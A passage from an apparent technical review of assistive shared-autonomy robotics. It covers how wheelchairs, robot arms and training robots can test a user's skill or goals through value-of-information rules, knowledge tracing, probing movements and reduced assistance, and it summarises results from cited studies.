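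Still, Javdani and colleagues had good reasons for the choice. They assumed that the user keeps supplying commands, so the robot would learn about the goal without special effort, and they cite work in other domains where the approximation did about as well as methods that gather information explicitly. The approximation is also fast. Javdani reports that his system updated 50 times a second, while general POMDP solvers for continuous movements took several seconds to select an action, which would make an arm feel unresponsive. Explicit information gathering would also be unpleasant for the user, because the robot would move the arm to wherever the commands for different goals differ most, which may be far from the cup.

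This case is strong for goals, since someone who wants the left cup will sooner or later push left, but its first premise fails for capability. A heavily assisted driver also gives commands constantly, but Aronson and Short's players steered much more loosely when they were helped, so those commands are poor evidence of what she would do alone. Uncertainty about her ability can last as long as the help does. Hindsight optimization is therefore a reasonable way to choose help at each moment but a bad way to decide whether the driver needs help at all.

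Javdani describes the methods in the two halves of his thesis as extremes. One gathers information before acting, and the other acts at once, "hoping uncertainty resolves itself over time". He suggests combining them by gathering information only until hindsight optimization would perform well despite the remaining uncertainty. For a wheelchair, that might mean a short period of testing when the chair is new, followed by ordinary assistance.

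He also points out that a decision can serve as a test. The controller could skip the supervised trial and hand control to the user at an ordinary doorway. This gives up 6 points, the gap between +4 and −2. If it is as informative as the trial, it is worthwhile when at least five doorways follow, rather than three. It may be the only possible test when no therapist is available.

### Putting a price on the user's effort

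The doorway example uses a single cost of 3 for the trial's whole burden on the driver. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (Vats, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) assigns separate costs to different requests. Its planner, COIL, is for a robot that sorts objects alongside a person. Doing a job itself costs the robot 10. Asking the person to do the job costs 80, asking how they would like it done costs 20, and asking them to teach the robot a new skill costs 50, 100 or 200, depending on how hard the person finds teaching. A botched job, or one done in a way the person dislikes, costs 100.

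Before each job, COIL finds a low-cost plan for all the remaining jobs under its current beliefs. It then makes a new plan for each possible answer to a question about the person's preference and averages the costs of these plans, weighted by how likely each answer is. It asks the question only if this average plus 20, which accounts for the user's effort, is no higher than the cost of the current plan. This is the value-of-information rule, looking one question ahead.

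Vats and colleagues compared COIL with a planner that chose requests by information gain. In a grid-world simulation with 15 objects and a teaching cost of 100, COIL asked about preferences 4.1 times on average and had a total cost of 840, while the information-gain planner asked 6.9 times and had a total cost of 974. In a simulated packing task with a teaching cost of 200, the information-gain planner asked an average of 6.4 questions about how the robot should handle the objects, then gave all 30 jobs to the person, so none of the answers could have mattered. But those questions accounted for only 128 of its total cost of 2,528. COIL's total was 2,099, and most of its advantage came from learning a few skills that it could reuse.

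These planners learned about preferences and what the robot could be taught, so the results don't show how well the rule would work for testing a user's ability. COIL also needs the list of jobs in advance, whereas a wheelchair controller would have to estimate how many doorways lie ahead.

The experimenters simulated the users and set the costs, and those costs decided some of the results. In the grid world, all the planners had the same total cost when teaching was set at 50. At that setting, learning to handle an object that appears only once has a total cost of 80 (50 for the lesson, 20 for the question and 10 for the job), the same as asking the person to do it.

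In *To Ask or Not To Ask*, Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024) estimated the workload of answering a robot's questions from people's own ratings. Their robot spears pieces of food and can ask the diner how to pick up an unfamiliar one. In an online study, 14 people with mobility limitations, 3 occupational therapists simulating such limitations and 89 people without them answered a robot's questions, often while doing another task, and rated how demanding, rushed and effortful each answer was. The researchers used these ratings to build a model that predicts workload from the type of question and the questions that came before, so the predicted workload can change during a meal. The robot asks when the second-best way of picking up the food might beat the apparent best by more than the predicted workload times an adjustable factor. Because this rule uses the worst-case gap rather than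 the expected one, the robot may ask about a large but unlikely risk.

### Who sets the prices, and what no price should buy

Even after the effort of a test has been measured, it has to be weighed against task success. Banerjee and colleagues give task success a weight between 0 and 1 and give the remainder to workload. At a success weight of 0.7, a question with a predicted workload of 0.4 is worth asking if it raises the chance of success by more than 17 percentage points. At a weight of 0.4, it has to raise the chance by more than 60 points. They describe the weight as the user's preference, which seems right, but somebody has to ask the user for it or choose it on their behalf.

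Group averages are a poor substitute for knowing how much work an individual user finds the questions. Participants with limitations and therapists, taken together, rated the questions as slightly more work than the other participants did (0.40 against 0.36). In simulation, a robot using the first group's ratings asked questions about 33% of foods, while one using the second group's ratings asked about 87%. The first robot's average success rate was also about half as high (0.34 against 0.67), so asking less to spare disabled users work meant dropping more food. These averages come from only three simulated runs and vary widely. When 19 people then tried the real robot, the only participant with severe limitations, a 46-year-old with multiple sclerosis, rated the workload as low under every method, including the one that always asked. The researchers suggest that this person was used to asking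 for help in daily life.

For the wheelchair, the values assigned to outcomes can determine whether a test happens. Suppose a cautious clinic counts a failed doorway as −40 instead of −20. Handing over control then requires a belief above 0.88. The trial becomes worthless because a pass raises the belief only to 0.87, and the driver gets permanent help without a chance to show what she can do. If the clinic keeps the −20 but she values driving herself at +14 instead of +10, the trial adds 3.48 per doorway, enough to justify it at the first one. Both sets of values are defensible, but the first would keep her from driving even though nobody had decided that she can't. The user should at least set the value of driving alone, since nobody else knows it. Javdani proposes learning which kinds of help make people feel less in control and penalizing those more heavily, and a designer could penalize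 tests in the same way.

A designer should rule out tests that could injure the driver, whatever their calculated value, before comparing the rest, and should let her refuse any that remain. Otherwise, a long enough horizon can justify almost any test. Over 1,000 doorways the trial is worth 1,320, so an equally informative test that cost her 1,000, perhaps an unprotected run down a steep ramp, would also count as worthwhile. The designer should limit the harm a failure can do rather than the chance of failure, because a test that everyone passes would reveal nothing. The doorway trial ends in failure 38% of the time, but it takes place at low speed with somebody ready to stop the chair, which limits the harm.

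## How can a system choose the tasks that reveal most about a user's skill?

The supervised trial at the doorway tests one ability. Driving a wheelchair takes several, such as holding a line, reversing and turning on the spot, and a single trip can require all of them. A controller that can run only a few tests has to choose which skills each one should cover. Most methods for doing this come from tutoring software, whose designers have worked on the problem since the 1990s to avoid giving students exercises on skills they already have. Researchers have tried few of these methods on assistive devices.

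### Mastery, guesses and slips

Bayesian knowledge tracing treats each skill as either mastered or not, and keeps a probability of mastery, b, for each one. Two error rates connect mastery with performance. The guess rate, G, is the chance of succeeding without having mastered the skill, and the slip rate, S, is the chance of failing despite having mastered it. Bayes' rule then gives the update:

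after a success: new b = b(1 − S) / [b(1 − S) + (1 − b)G]

after a failure: new b = bS / [bS + (1 − b)(1 − G)]

*BKT-POMDP* (Salomons, Akdere and Scassellati, 2021) measured these rates in people building electronic circuits and found an average guess rate of 0.28 and slip rate of 0.10. From a belief of 0.5, a success raises b to 0.45 / 0.59, or about 0.76, and a failure lowers it to 0.05 / 0.41, or about 0.12. The failure is more informative here because lucky guesses were more common than slips. A success can be more informative when slips are more common. Suppose an able driver with a tremor clips a narrow door frame on 30% of attempts, and a driver without the skill gets through on only 5%. A clean pass then raises the belief from 0.5 to 0.93, while a clip lowers it only to 0.24.

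The full model adds a chance, T, that practising an unmastered skill leads to mastery. After each update, b rises by (1 − b)T, so with T = 0.2 the 0.12 that follows a failure becomes 0.30. *Equity and Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* (2022) explains that in the standard model a mastered skill stays mastered. This assumption is a poor fit for a driver with a progressive disease, because under it her new failures can only be slips, or her earlier successes lucky guesses.

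### Scoring a task that tests several skills

Knowledge tracing updates beliefs but doesn't choose tasks. BKT-POMDP adds that step. For every task still available, the software does the following:

1. It lists the possible results, such as "switch right, resistor wrong".
2. It calculates the probability of each result from the current beliefs and the guess and slip rates.
3. It works out what the beliefs would be after each result.
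4. It measures how much further those beliefs would be from complete uncertainty, which is 0.5 for every skill.
5. It averages this over the results and picks the task with the highest average.

This average equals the expected information gain summed over all the skills in the task. It does not measure whether any decision would change. The amounts below are one skill's contribution, calculated with the average rates from the circuit study.

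| Current belief | After a success | After a failure | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.11 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.31 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.13 bits |

A task that tests two skills at 0.5 scores 0.63 bits, which beats a task that tests four skills at 0.9 (0.53 bits). The rule therefore favours skills the system is uncertain about. It also favours tasks that test many skills, because adding a skill never lowers the score and the score doesn't account for effort. For a wheelchair, the rule would pick the route with the most manoeuvres, so a designer would have to subtract the user's burden from the score.

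BKT-POMDP avoids most of the computation of a full POMDP because it looks only one task ahead and keeps one probability per skill. For 20 skills, it stores 20 probabilities, while an ordinary POMDP would need one for each of the 2²⁰ (about a million) possible combinations of mastered and unmastered skills.

The drawback of BKT-POMDP is that it assumes skills are independent. If a weak grip impairs both reversing and turning, a driver's failure to reverse is evidence that she will struggle to turn, but BKT-POMDP doesn't update its estimate of her turning skill and has to test it separately. *Reducing Robotic Upper-Limb Assessment Time While Maintaining Precision* (2025) cites earlier work that looked for similarities between robotic tasks to shorten the assessment of stroke patients, which helps only if the result of one task predicts the result of another.

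The method also needs a separate result for each skill. A circuit board provides this because anyone can see which piece is wrong, but a scrape on a door frame doesn't show whether the driver misjudged the line, turned too late or went too fast.

### What selection gained in tests

Salomons and colleagues compared BKT-POMDP with three other ways of choosing tasks. Random picks tasks at random, Hand-crafted picks the task whose skills have gone untested the longest, and Optimal uses the user's true skills, which no real system would have. They ran 100 simulated rounds, each with 20 skills, 200 tasks that tested one to five skills each, and a new user who had a 50% chance of having mastered each skill. Each policy chose 40 tasks. After 10, 20 and 30 tasks, BKT-POMDP's estimates of the user's skills were significantly closer to the truth than those of Hand-crafted and Random, and did not differ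 significantly from Optimal's.

These conditions favored the method because the simulated users guessed and slipped exactly as the model assumes, and the software had the correct rates for both. Some of the lead over Random probably also came from task size, since the methods were compared by number of tasks and Random would often have drawn small ones.

The gain was much smaller with real people. Twenty-three participants each completed 12 circuit tasks without feedback. The tasks tested 14 skills: choosing each of six pieces, placing each of them, and orienting the two whose direction matters. The researchers then replayed each person's results in the order that each policy would have chosen. BKT-POMDP was significantly better than Random after three tasks, but not after five or seven. It was not significantly better than Hand-crafted at any of these points.

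With only 12 tasks to choose from, selection had little room to help, because every policy ends up setting all 12. But the result is still a useful guide for assistive devices, where the number of safe and tolerable tests will probably be nearer 12 than 200. With a list that short, testing whatever has gone longest without a test may do almost as well, and it needs no guess or slip rates. (The circuit study calculated its rates from the same participants' results, so a new system would have to start with worse ones.)

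The circuit skills also violated the independence assumption. Anyone who chose the wrong piece automatically failed at placing it and, if its orientation mattered, at orienting it. Choosing the wrong light would therefore count as three failures and lower three beliefs from 0.5 to about 0.12, even if the person knew which way round a light goes.

### Judging skill before the task is over

Ordinary knowledge tracing updates its estimate only after a finished answer, but a circuit takes minutes to build and a tutor may want to step in sooner. If the software checks the board every second and counts each missing piece as a failure, it will rate every user as unskilled at the start. With guess and slip rates of 0.1, one such check lowers the estimated probability that the user has the skill from 0.5 to 0.1, and a second lowers it to about 0.01.

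Salomons and Scassellati (2024), in *Time-dependant Bayesian knowledge tracing*, made two changes. They averaged the estimate over several recent checks, so briefly removing a piece has little effect on it. They also added the probability that the person has attempted the skill yet, which rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the time the skill is expected to take. If that time is 60 steps, a missing piece lowers a belief of 0.5 to 0.48 at step 6, 0.37 at step 30 and 0.1 at step 60.

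In 1,000 simulated rounds, this version had the smallest error at steps 30, 80 and 130 of a 180-step task. At step 180, according to the results table, the version that updates at every step had a smaller error (0.44 against 0.63), because by then everyone had had time to show what they knew. Early accuracy still helped when the software used its estimates to choose what to teach. Simulated learners gained 1.44 skills on average, compared with 0.42 to 1.00 under the older versions and 1.89 under a tutor with perfect knowledge.

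The same problem arises for a wheelchair controller when a driver stops in front of a door, because she may be stuck or she may be lining up. Interpreting the pause depends heavily on how long the task is expected to take. Salomons and Scassellati got their expected time from an electronic engineering student. If a designer got it by timing uninjured drivers, the controller would misclassify slowness as inability.

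A user study also tested the method, using a robot arm to teach 17 circuit skills. Participants showed 5.83 skills on average before the session and 9.67 after it. There was no control group, so practice alone may explain some of the gain. The reported statistics are also consistent with 18 or 19 participants, although the study lists 37. The robot chose tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard, rather than those that would reveal the most about a person's skill. For each task, it multiplied each skill's difficulty by the probability that the person lacked that skill and added up the results. It then picked the task whose total was closest to a fixed value.

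### Practising the weakest skill

Testing a user's skill and teaching it can call for different tasks. Suppose a system puts the probability that a driver can reverse at 0.1, get through a doorway at 0.5 and hold a line at 0.9. By the table above, a tester would choose the doorway, which would yield 0.31 bits. A tutor might choose reversing, which would yield only 0.11 bits, because the driver needs the most practice at it.

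CANINE, a system that teaches blind people to walk with a robot guide dog, follows the coach's rule. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CANINE*, split the job of getting through a doorway into three sub-skills: following the robot to the door, opening the door and entering the room. For each one, the software keeps an estimate of how long the user takes and how uncertain that estimate is. It increases the uncertainty a little before each update, so old results gradually lose weight. It then converts the time into a score between 0 and 1:

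proficiency = (novice time − user's time) / (novice time − expert time)

The novice time is 40 seconds for every sub-skill, and the expert time is 5 seconds for opening the door and 10 for entering the room. A user who takes 19 seconds on each scores 0.6 for opening and 0.7 for entering, so CANINE has her practise opening doors. After each attempt, a language model uses images from a chest camera to diagnose what went wrong, and the system gives spoken advice, such as standing closer before reaching for the handle. Most of the measurements come from two earlier practice runs that each cover all three sub-skills.

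In simulations with 500 learners, this approach taught three sub-skills in an average of 38.5 practice attempts, against 49.1 for a fixed rotation and 47.6 for a rule that used only the latest results. With 15 sub-skills, 94% of learners mastered all of them within the allowed practice, compared with 90% under the rotation and 66% under the latest-results rule. That rule kept switching skills after one bad attempt or dropping a skill after one good one. Keeping a running belief about the learner's skills evidently helps, although the fixed rotation again did fairly well.

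The main experiment had 20 blindfolded sighted participants, after a pilot with two others. Ten trained with CANINE, for up to six attempts at single sub-skills, and ten made three complete runs with general instructions. The CANINE group cut its time to open the door by 8.6 seconds, against 4.5 for the other group, and its time to enter the room by 7.0 seconds, against 2.3. The groups didn't differ significantly in getting to the door, which only requires following the robot. These are good results for CANINE as a whole, but the groups differed in three ways at once (separate sub-skills, personal feedback and adaptive choice), so the experiment can't show how much the choice of task contributed. A human expert later coached the ten people who had trained with CANINE, and seven of them preferred the human.

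Five of the ten returned two weeks later, faster at opening the door and slightly slower at the other two sub-skills. Yu and colleagues also coached a totally blind man of 70 who had used robot guide dogs before. He couldn't find the door handle on his first trial, but with coaching his time to open the door fell from 22.4 to 9.1 seconds. This improvement is encouraging, but it comes from one person with no comparison. He asked for touch cues to supplement the speech, and for a way to pause, replay or skip the feedback.

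CANINE's rule assumes that the weakest skill is the one that practice will improve most. Srivastava, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2025) question this in *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching*, using a racing simulator with shared control. Their method, Z-COACH, compares a student's laps with and without help and picks the skill for which help makes the biggest difference. A professional coach watched videos of 20 students and ranked steering, braking and throttle in the order he would teach them. He thought most students needed to work on the throttle before practising braking. Z-COACH's rankings agreed with his more than 90% of the time for the ten students who had driven with the controller supplying 80% of the steering, throttle and braking. Agreement was significantly lower when the calculation left out the assisted laps.

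In a later stage with 30 other students, those who practised the chosen skill cut their lap times by an average of 29 seconds, compared with 11 seconds for those who practised alone. The first group had full control of the chosen skill while the car helped with the rest, so this form of practice may have contributed as much to the benefit as the choice of skill. A wheelchair clinic could use the comparison to separate a skill worth teaching now from one that should wait, but a large improvement with help doesn't mean the driver can manage alone.

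### Paying a robot to learn about its user

Another option is to give the system a reward for learning while it does its ordinary job. Martins, Al Tair and colleagues (2018), in *αPOMDP*, did this for a social robot that can ask questions, move closer or speak more loudly. Each action may leave the user more or less satisfied, and the robot doesn't know in advance how a given user will respond. Its reward has two parts:

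reward = expected improvement in the user's state + entropy of the predicted response

The second part is a bonus for actions whose effects are still uncertain, and it shrinks as the robot learns. In 1,000 simulated runs of 100 actions, the bonus raised the share of time users spent in the best three of nine states from 59% to 71%. The remaining entropy in the robot's predictions fell from 2.4 to 0.70 bits.

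Those figures come from a robot that recalculated its plan after every action. When it recalculated only every 20 actions, the bonus did harm, and time in the best states fell from 51% to 35%, barely above the 33% expected by chance. Presumably the robot kept trying actions that had seemed uncertain at the last recalculation, long after it had learned what they did. An assistive controller with such a bonus would need to update just as promptly, or it would keep testing a user whose skill it had already estimated.

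In seven trials with people, each about ten minutes long, the robot's uncertainty fell, but it had too little time to keep users in the best states. These trials measured how people responded to a robot, not their skill. The bonus could be adapted to skill by basing it on uncertainty about b, but it would still have to be small enough that the controller doesn't send a driver through doorways just to learn about their skill.

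### When users bring their own tasks

A tutor can choose exercises from a list, but the owner of a wheelchair or robot arm decides which tasks to do. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), which covers robot arms for household jobs, has the robot identify plausible goals in the current scene because defining every possible goal in advance is impractical. Such a controller can't search a full list of tasks for the most revealing one, and it may be unable to predict the next task.

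A system can still learn about a user's skill from tasks it did not choose. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) describes a system that assigns each robot failure, as it occurs, to the human operator who seems best suited to it, while balancing the workload. The system then uses the results to update its estimates of each operator's capabilities. This is a sensible way to get robots moving again, but an operator with a low starting estimate may get few chances to prove it wrong.

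A separate assessment session lets the system choose the tasks. In one such session, *Modeling Personalized Difficulty of Rehabilitation Exercises Using Causal Trees* (2025) had stroke patients reach for 100 evenly spaced points in random order. This covers the space thoroughly, but many of the reaches reveal little because the patient obviously can or can't touch the point.

In *Assessment-driven selection and adaptation of exercise difficulty in robot-assisted therapy*, Metzger, Lambercy and colleagues (2014) chose each test based on the patient's earlier answers. Their robot opened a stroke patient's hidden hand to two widths, and the patient judged which was wider. The difference started at 6 mm, then shrank or grew until the patient was right about 75% of the time. That level is halfway between guessing and always being right, so the tests concentrated near the smallest difference the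 patient could feel. The robot stopped testing after at most 20 minutes to prevent fatigue.

Metzger and colleagues used this and two other assessments to set the difficulty of seven hand exercises for six patients, aiming for a success rate of 70%. The average was 62% at the start and 64% over four weeks of therapy. Adaptive testing is therefore practical for patients with mild impairments at least, although the study had no comparison group that took ordinary tests. *Towards a Platform for Robot-Assisted Minimally-Supervised Therapy of Hand Function* (2021) uses a similar assessment in a robot meant to need little supervision. Both robots test hand function, which is easier to isolate than driving.

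On a wheelchair, the choice of task may matter less than the amount of help, because help acts like a high guess rate and lets a driver succeed without the skill. With the pass rates from the earlier doorway example and a belief of 0.5, an unassisted attempt yields 0.21 bits and a heavily assisted one yields 0.005. Even the best choice of doorway would reveal almost nothing if the controller did most of the steering.

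After a short assessment when the chair is new, the controller could let the driver choose her trips and decide only which parts of them to test. If she is going to the kitchen anyway, and the route includes a straight corridor she has mastered and a doorway she may not be able to manage, the controller can offer her control at the doorway. Salomons and colleagues point out that a designer can give more weight to skills that matter more, and the controller can base those weights on the trips she takes. It doesn't need to find out whether she can reverse up a ramp if she never has to.

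## What can a robot learn by moving first and watching the response?

A controller can also test its user by moving the device slightly and recording how the user responds. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) describes a self-driving car that chose its movements partly for the information they would yield. As a result, the car edged towards another driver's lane, which makes an attentive driver brake while a distracted one keeps going.

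A robot can learn far more about people by provoking a response than by only watching them. *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering* describes a robot that moves among walking people and estimates three personality traits for each person from how they walk. In simulation, choosing paths that provoked responses reduced the error of these estimates by 29.2% and their uncertainty by 79.9%, compared with passive inference. Uncertainty fell much more than error, so a designer would want to check that the more confident estimates are also accurate. The method assumes that personality is the only hidden influence on how people walk. Researchers who design probing actions for assistive devices have mostly tried to estimate the user's goal instead of personality.

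### Moving to where the goals separate

When a robot hand has one cup ahead to its left and another ahead to its right, the robot can tell which one the user wants if the user pushes the hand sideways, but not if they push it forward. *Active Intent Disambiguation, Control Interpretation, and Arbitration for Assistive Robotics* (Gopinath, 2022) uses a similar example to explain why some of a user's movements are more informative to the robot than others.

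Brooks and Szafir (2019), in *Balanced Information Gathering and Goal-Oriented Actions in Shared Autonomy*, had a robot seek out such situations. It moves to states where the user's next input should be informative, and balances these moves against progress towards the goal it has inferred. The general form of such a balance is:

score of a move = progress towards the likely goal + λ × expected information gain

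At λ = 0 the robot only helps, and at a high λ it mostly tests. In a study of people who were multitasking, Brooks and Szafir compared their balanced system with plain teleoperation and with shared autonomy that only pursued the inferred goal. With either kind of shared autonomy, the robot's belief settled on a goal faster and people finished the task faster than with teleoperation. The two kinds of shared autonomy had different strengths, so testing was not a clear improvement on ordinary help.

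University of Colorado Boulder's *Shared Autonomy for Teleoperation* explains that once the robot has found the goal, it can continue alone. This suits a busy operator, but the robot can no longer learn about her skill because she has stopped steering.

A robot can also probe without moving, by changing what the user's commands do. Somebody who drives a robot arm with switches in a headrest can control only one direction of movement at a time. One switch cycles through the directions, called control modes, and the other two move the arm back and forth. Gopinath and Argall (2020), in *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots*, wrote an algorithm that picks the mode in which the user's next command would best separate the goals. For each direction, it simulates a push and predicts the new goal probabilities, then calculates:

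separation = 0.5 × (highest probability × gap between the top two × sum of the gaps between all pairs) + 0.5 × spread in how fast the probabilities would go on changing

With the two cups, a sideways push might give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so the first bracket is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.58. A forward push leaves them at 0.5 each, so the bracket is 0. This rule of thumb isn't a true measure of information, but it ranks the directions sensibly.

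Eight people tried the algorithm on a real arm, reaching for one of five objects or pouring out a cup and putting it down. They could press a button to have the algorithm choose the mode, and had to do so at least once per trial. With head switches, the algorithm significantly reduced total button presses. With a joystick, people made fewer mode changes themselves, but their requests to the algorithm offset the reduction. Completion times didn't differ significantly with either interface. Twelve of 160 trials failed when the algorithm was available and 2 of 96 when it wasn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

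Participants often asked for a mode and then switched out of it without giving a command, which wasted the probe. Gopinath and Argall suggest that the participants may not have understood how their commands could help the robot.

### Why a limited interface brings in capability

The more limited the interface, the more a goal probe depends on what the user can physically do with it. A sip-and-puff user has to remember which signal moves the robot where, and then produce it with her breath. Gopinath argues a controller should model these two steps separately.

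Gopinath, Thompson and Argall, in *Information Theoretic Intent Disambiguation via Contextual Nudges for Assistive Shared Control*, do this for each user. Before the main task, the software shows a robot movement and asks which signal would cause it, then shows a signal and asks the user to produce it. The results give her error rates at each step, so the robot has a small capability test behind it before it starts looking for goals. It then rates possible positions and control modes by how much her next signal would reveal:

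information = sum over goals of P(goal) × sum over signals of P(signal given the goal) × log₂ [P(signal given the goal) / P(signal)]

It then subtracts λ times the expected distance to the goal, which keeps the robot from moving to a very informative place far from anything the user wants.

Suppose two goals are equally likely, and from some position the user must puff to reach one and sip to reach the other. If she never mixes them up, her next signal gives the robot 1 bit of information about her goal. If she gives the wrong signal 5% of the time, it gives 0.71 bits, and at 30% only 0.12. The robot should therefore choose its position based on which signals the user confuses. If she confuses hard and soft puffs 30% of the time but sips and puffs only 5% of the time, it should move to where one goal requires a sip and the other a puff. If those error rates were reversed, it should move to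 where one requires a hard puff and the other a soft puff.

Nine people tested the method by steering a simulated robot with a sip-and-puff device. The person and the robot took turns, and the robot's turn began when the person paused for about two seconds. If the robot was unsure of the goal, it probed by moving to the most informative state nearby. Otherwise it moved towards the most likely goal, as it always did in the comparison condition. With probing, people took significantly fewer turns, changed modes less often and finished sooner. The robot also gave stronger help during their turns, because it was more confident about where they were going. Success rates were similar, at 93% and 90%.

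The participants' own ratings were more mixed. On average, they thought that the probing robot worked out their goal faster, but that the other robot was better at helping them reach it.

The same formula can measure what a signal reveals about capability, and the answer is awkward. Suppose the robot already knows the goal, and wants to know whether the user's error rate is 5% or 30%, with even odds. One signal is then worth about 0.09 bits. If instead there are two equally likely goals that call for opposite signals, one signal is worth nothing, because she will sip half the time whichever error rate she has. (A run of signals would help, since a reliable user repeats herself and an unreliable one wavers.)

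The best position for identifying a driver's goal can therefore be the worst one for testing their skill. To test skill, the controller should look for places where every plausible goal requires the same command, such as a doorway that leads to all the rooms the driver might be heading for. A controller designed to identify goals would skip that doorway, because the driver's command there wouldn't show which room they want.

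Evidence about goals also goes out of date much sooner than evidence about capability. Gopinath and Argall let the goal probabilities drift back towards equality whenever the user stops giving commands, which makes sense because she may have changed her mind. A capability estimate that did the same would lose evidence that was still useful whenever the user took a long break.

### Steering against the user

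Adaptability, the user's willingness to adopt a goal the robot proposes, is closer to capability because it describes the person rather than a single trip. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) estimate it with a robot arm that sometimes moves toward a different object from the one the user wants.

Two bottles stand on a table, and the robot's software treats one as the better choice, perhaps because the other is too heavy to lift. The hidden variable is α, the probability that a user who sees the arm heading for the bottle she doesn't want will switch to it at the next step. The robot keeps a joint belief over five possible values of α and which bottle she currently wants.

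In this system only the robot moves the arm, and the user's joystick input is only evidence of what she wants. If the planner were rewarded only for the bottles, her input would not affect its actions. To prevent this, Nikolaidis and colleagues give the robot 11 points for the better bottle, 10 for the other, and a penalty of 0.32 for each step on which it pursues a different bottle from hers. The penalty is smaller when the arm's movement leaves its target unclear.

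In a simplified version of the rule, one more step of disagreement loses 0.32 points and has probability α of gaining 1 point, so it is worthwhile if the average estimate of α is above 0.32. Suppose the robot gives equal odds to α being 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, an average of 0.5, and heads for the better bottle. If the user clearly keeps steering towards hers, each value's probability is multiplied by 1 − α, the average falls to 0.25, and the robot should give way. If she switches, the average rises to 0.75. The full planner makes the same trade-off, but looks further ahead and allows for noisy joystick movements.

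The researchers tested this with 51 people. After each participant chose a bottle, the experimenters made the other one the better choice. One group's robot always went for the better bottle, another's always followed the participant, and a third's adapted using the estimate of α. Over three attempts, the robot that always went for the better bottle scored significantly higher than the adaptive robot, which scored significantly higher than the one that always followed the participant. By the final attempt, 9 of the 16 people with the adaptive robot were steering towards its bottle. Only 2 of the 17 people whose robot always followed them ever changed.

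Trust in the adaptive robot averaged 3.94 out of 5, significantly higher than trust in the robot that never gave way. It did not differ significantly from trust in the obedient robot, but with groups this small, a modest loss of trust could easily have gone undetected.

The experimenters gave the higher performance score to whichever bottle the participant had not picked, so the score measures how often people ended up without their first choice. A higher score is an improvement only if the robot has good grounds for its preference. Simulated users who never gave way also sometimes got the robot's bottle, because they began by pushing straight ahead and the arm had nearly reached that bottle by the time the software identified them as stubborn.

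A designer could adapt this structure to capability by adding a skill level to the hidden state. The model would also need the chance of success at each level and a penalty for leaving the user to struggle. The planner would then test the user whenever doing so raised the expected total reward. It would need no special bonus for information, and it would not overlook the value of information as hindsight optimization does. The bottle task needed 520 states, and five skill levels would raise that to 2,600, which the solver that Nikolaidis and colleagues used could easily handle.

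The model should add skill to adaptability (α) rather than replace it. A user with a weak grip may stop resisting the arm because her hand is tired. A model that includes only adaptability would count this as willingness to switch, and the robot would then override her more often.

### Helping on a guess

In *active intention recognition*, the robot does useful work while still finding out what a person wants, and uses the result as evidence. *Uncertainty-Resilient Active Intention Recognition for Robotic Assistants* (Saborío, Vinci et al., 2025) describes such a system for a mobile robot that fetches parts for a worker. The worker assembles one of two kinds of insect hotel, a small wooden shelter, without telling the robot which.

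The robot's POMDP subtracts 0.5 points for an observation and 10 for fetching a part without enough information, so 20 observations lose as many points as one premature fetch. Fetching a part under ideal conditions earns 2 points. As a result, the robot tends to start with parts that both hotels need, and waits for more evidence before fetching one that only a single type uses. If every distinctive part is missing, waiting would reveal nothing, so the robot brings one, checks whether the worker uses it, and tries the other type if not.

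All 20 runs of one simulated scenario ended with a finished hotel. The runs averaged 344 seconds, of which the worker spent 227 waiting for parts, partly because planning was slow. A person who depends on a robot arm to eat or drink would find such delays hard to tolerate.

The system did worse with a slow or inactive worker. With little progress to observe, the robot brought whatever was missing, regardless of how far the assembly had got. This is a serious limitation for assistive devices, whose users are often slow because of an impairment. Such a user gives the robot less evidence per minute, and a model that doesn't include capability can't use her slowness as information about her.

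### When a probe looks like a mistake

All of these probes can hinder the user. An arm that moves sideways to test her response looks just like an arm that has misinterpreted her input, and she has to spend effort correcting it. If this happens often, she may reasonably decide the device is faulty.

Nikolaidis and colleagues address this by penalizing the robot for disagreeing with the user and having it give way to users who insist. Participants' trust ratings suggest that people will accept some opposition under these conditions. But the experimenters had told participants in the adaptive group that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs, and this warning probably made odd movements easier to forgive.

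Gopinath and Argall let the user decide when to request a mode change by pressing a button. People mostly pressed it early in a trial, when the robot knew least about their goal. Even so, only half of the eight participants called the system user-friendly, probably partly because there was a delay of 2 to 2.5 seconds after each request and the robot didn't explain its choice. The later turn-taking version keeps its probes small so that the robot seems to be nudging rather than taking over, and Gopinath and colleagues suggest letting users decide how far it may move. However, the user cannot interrupt the robot's turn. This is tolerable in a simulation, but a wheelchair driver must be able to stop the chair at any moment.

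In the crowd study, the researchers made the robot less aggressive by adjusting its parameters and adding an optimization step for people's comfort. A gentler probe is likely to be less informative, because able and struggling drivers will respond in much the same way to a drift they barely notice.

Another approach is to make the robot's movements easier to interpret. Liu and colleagues have the arm exaggerate its path, choosing movements that are much more probable for the goal it has inferred than for the most similar alternative. In a simulation with two targets close together, 20 participants reported whether they felt the robot had understood them halfway through each trial. They felt it had in 38% of trials with ordinary help and 96% with moderately exaggerated movement, though some found the most exaggerated setting too assertive. On a real arm, 15 people put in 27% less control effort,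 but the task took 12% longer.

A robot can test its guess about a user's goal by exaggerating its movement, because the user can let go of the joystick if the guess is right and correct the arm if it is wrong. This works better for estimating goals than skill, since a user who lets go shows nothing about what she can do. Liu and colleagues didn't test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong, and they warn that users might then find its movements harder to ignore.

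The simplest remedy would be to tell the user about the test, but this changes what the test measures. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* points out that people act differently when they are trying to teach a robot about themselves. This may help when estimating capability, since a user who knows about the test is more likely to show the best she can do. But if the chair announces that it is about to drift to the right and asks the driver to stay on course, the test will show whether she can correct a drift, not whether she would have noticed it without the warning.

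## What does reducing help reveal about ability?

A controller can also learn about its user by reducing its help and recording how much of the work she takes over. Most of the evidence comes from rehabilitation robots, which move a patient's arm or leg during exercise after a stroke or spinal cord injury. Therapists want these robots to give only the help a patient needs to complete a movement, an approach called assist-as-needed control. The simplest way to find that amount is to reduce the help gradually and see whether the patient makes up the difference.

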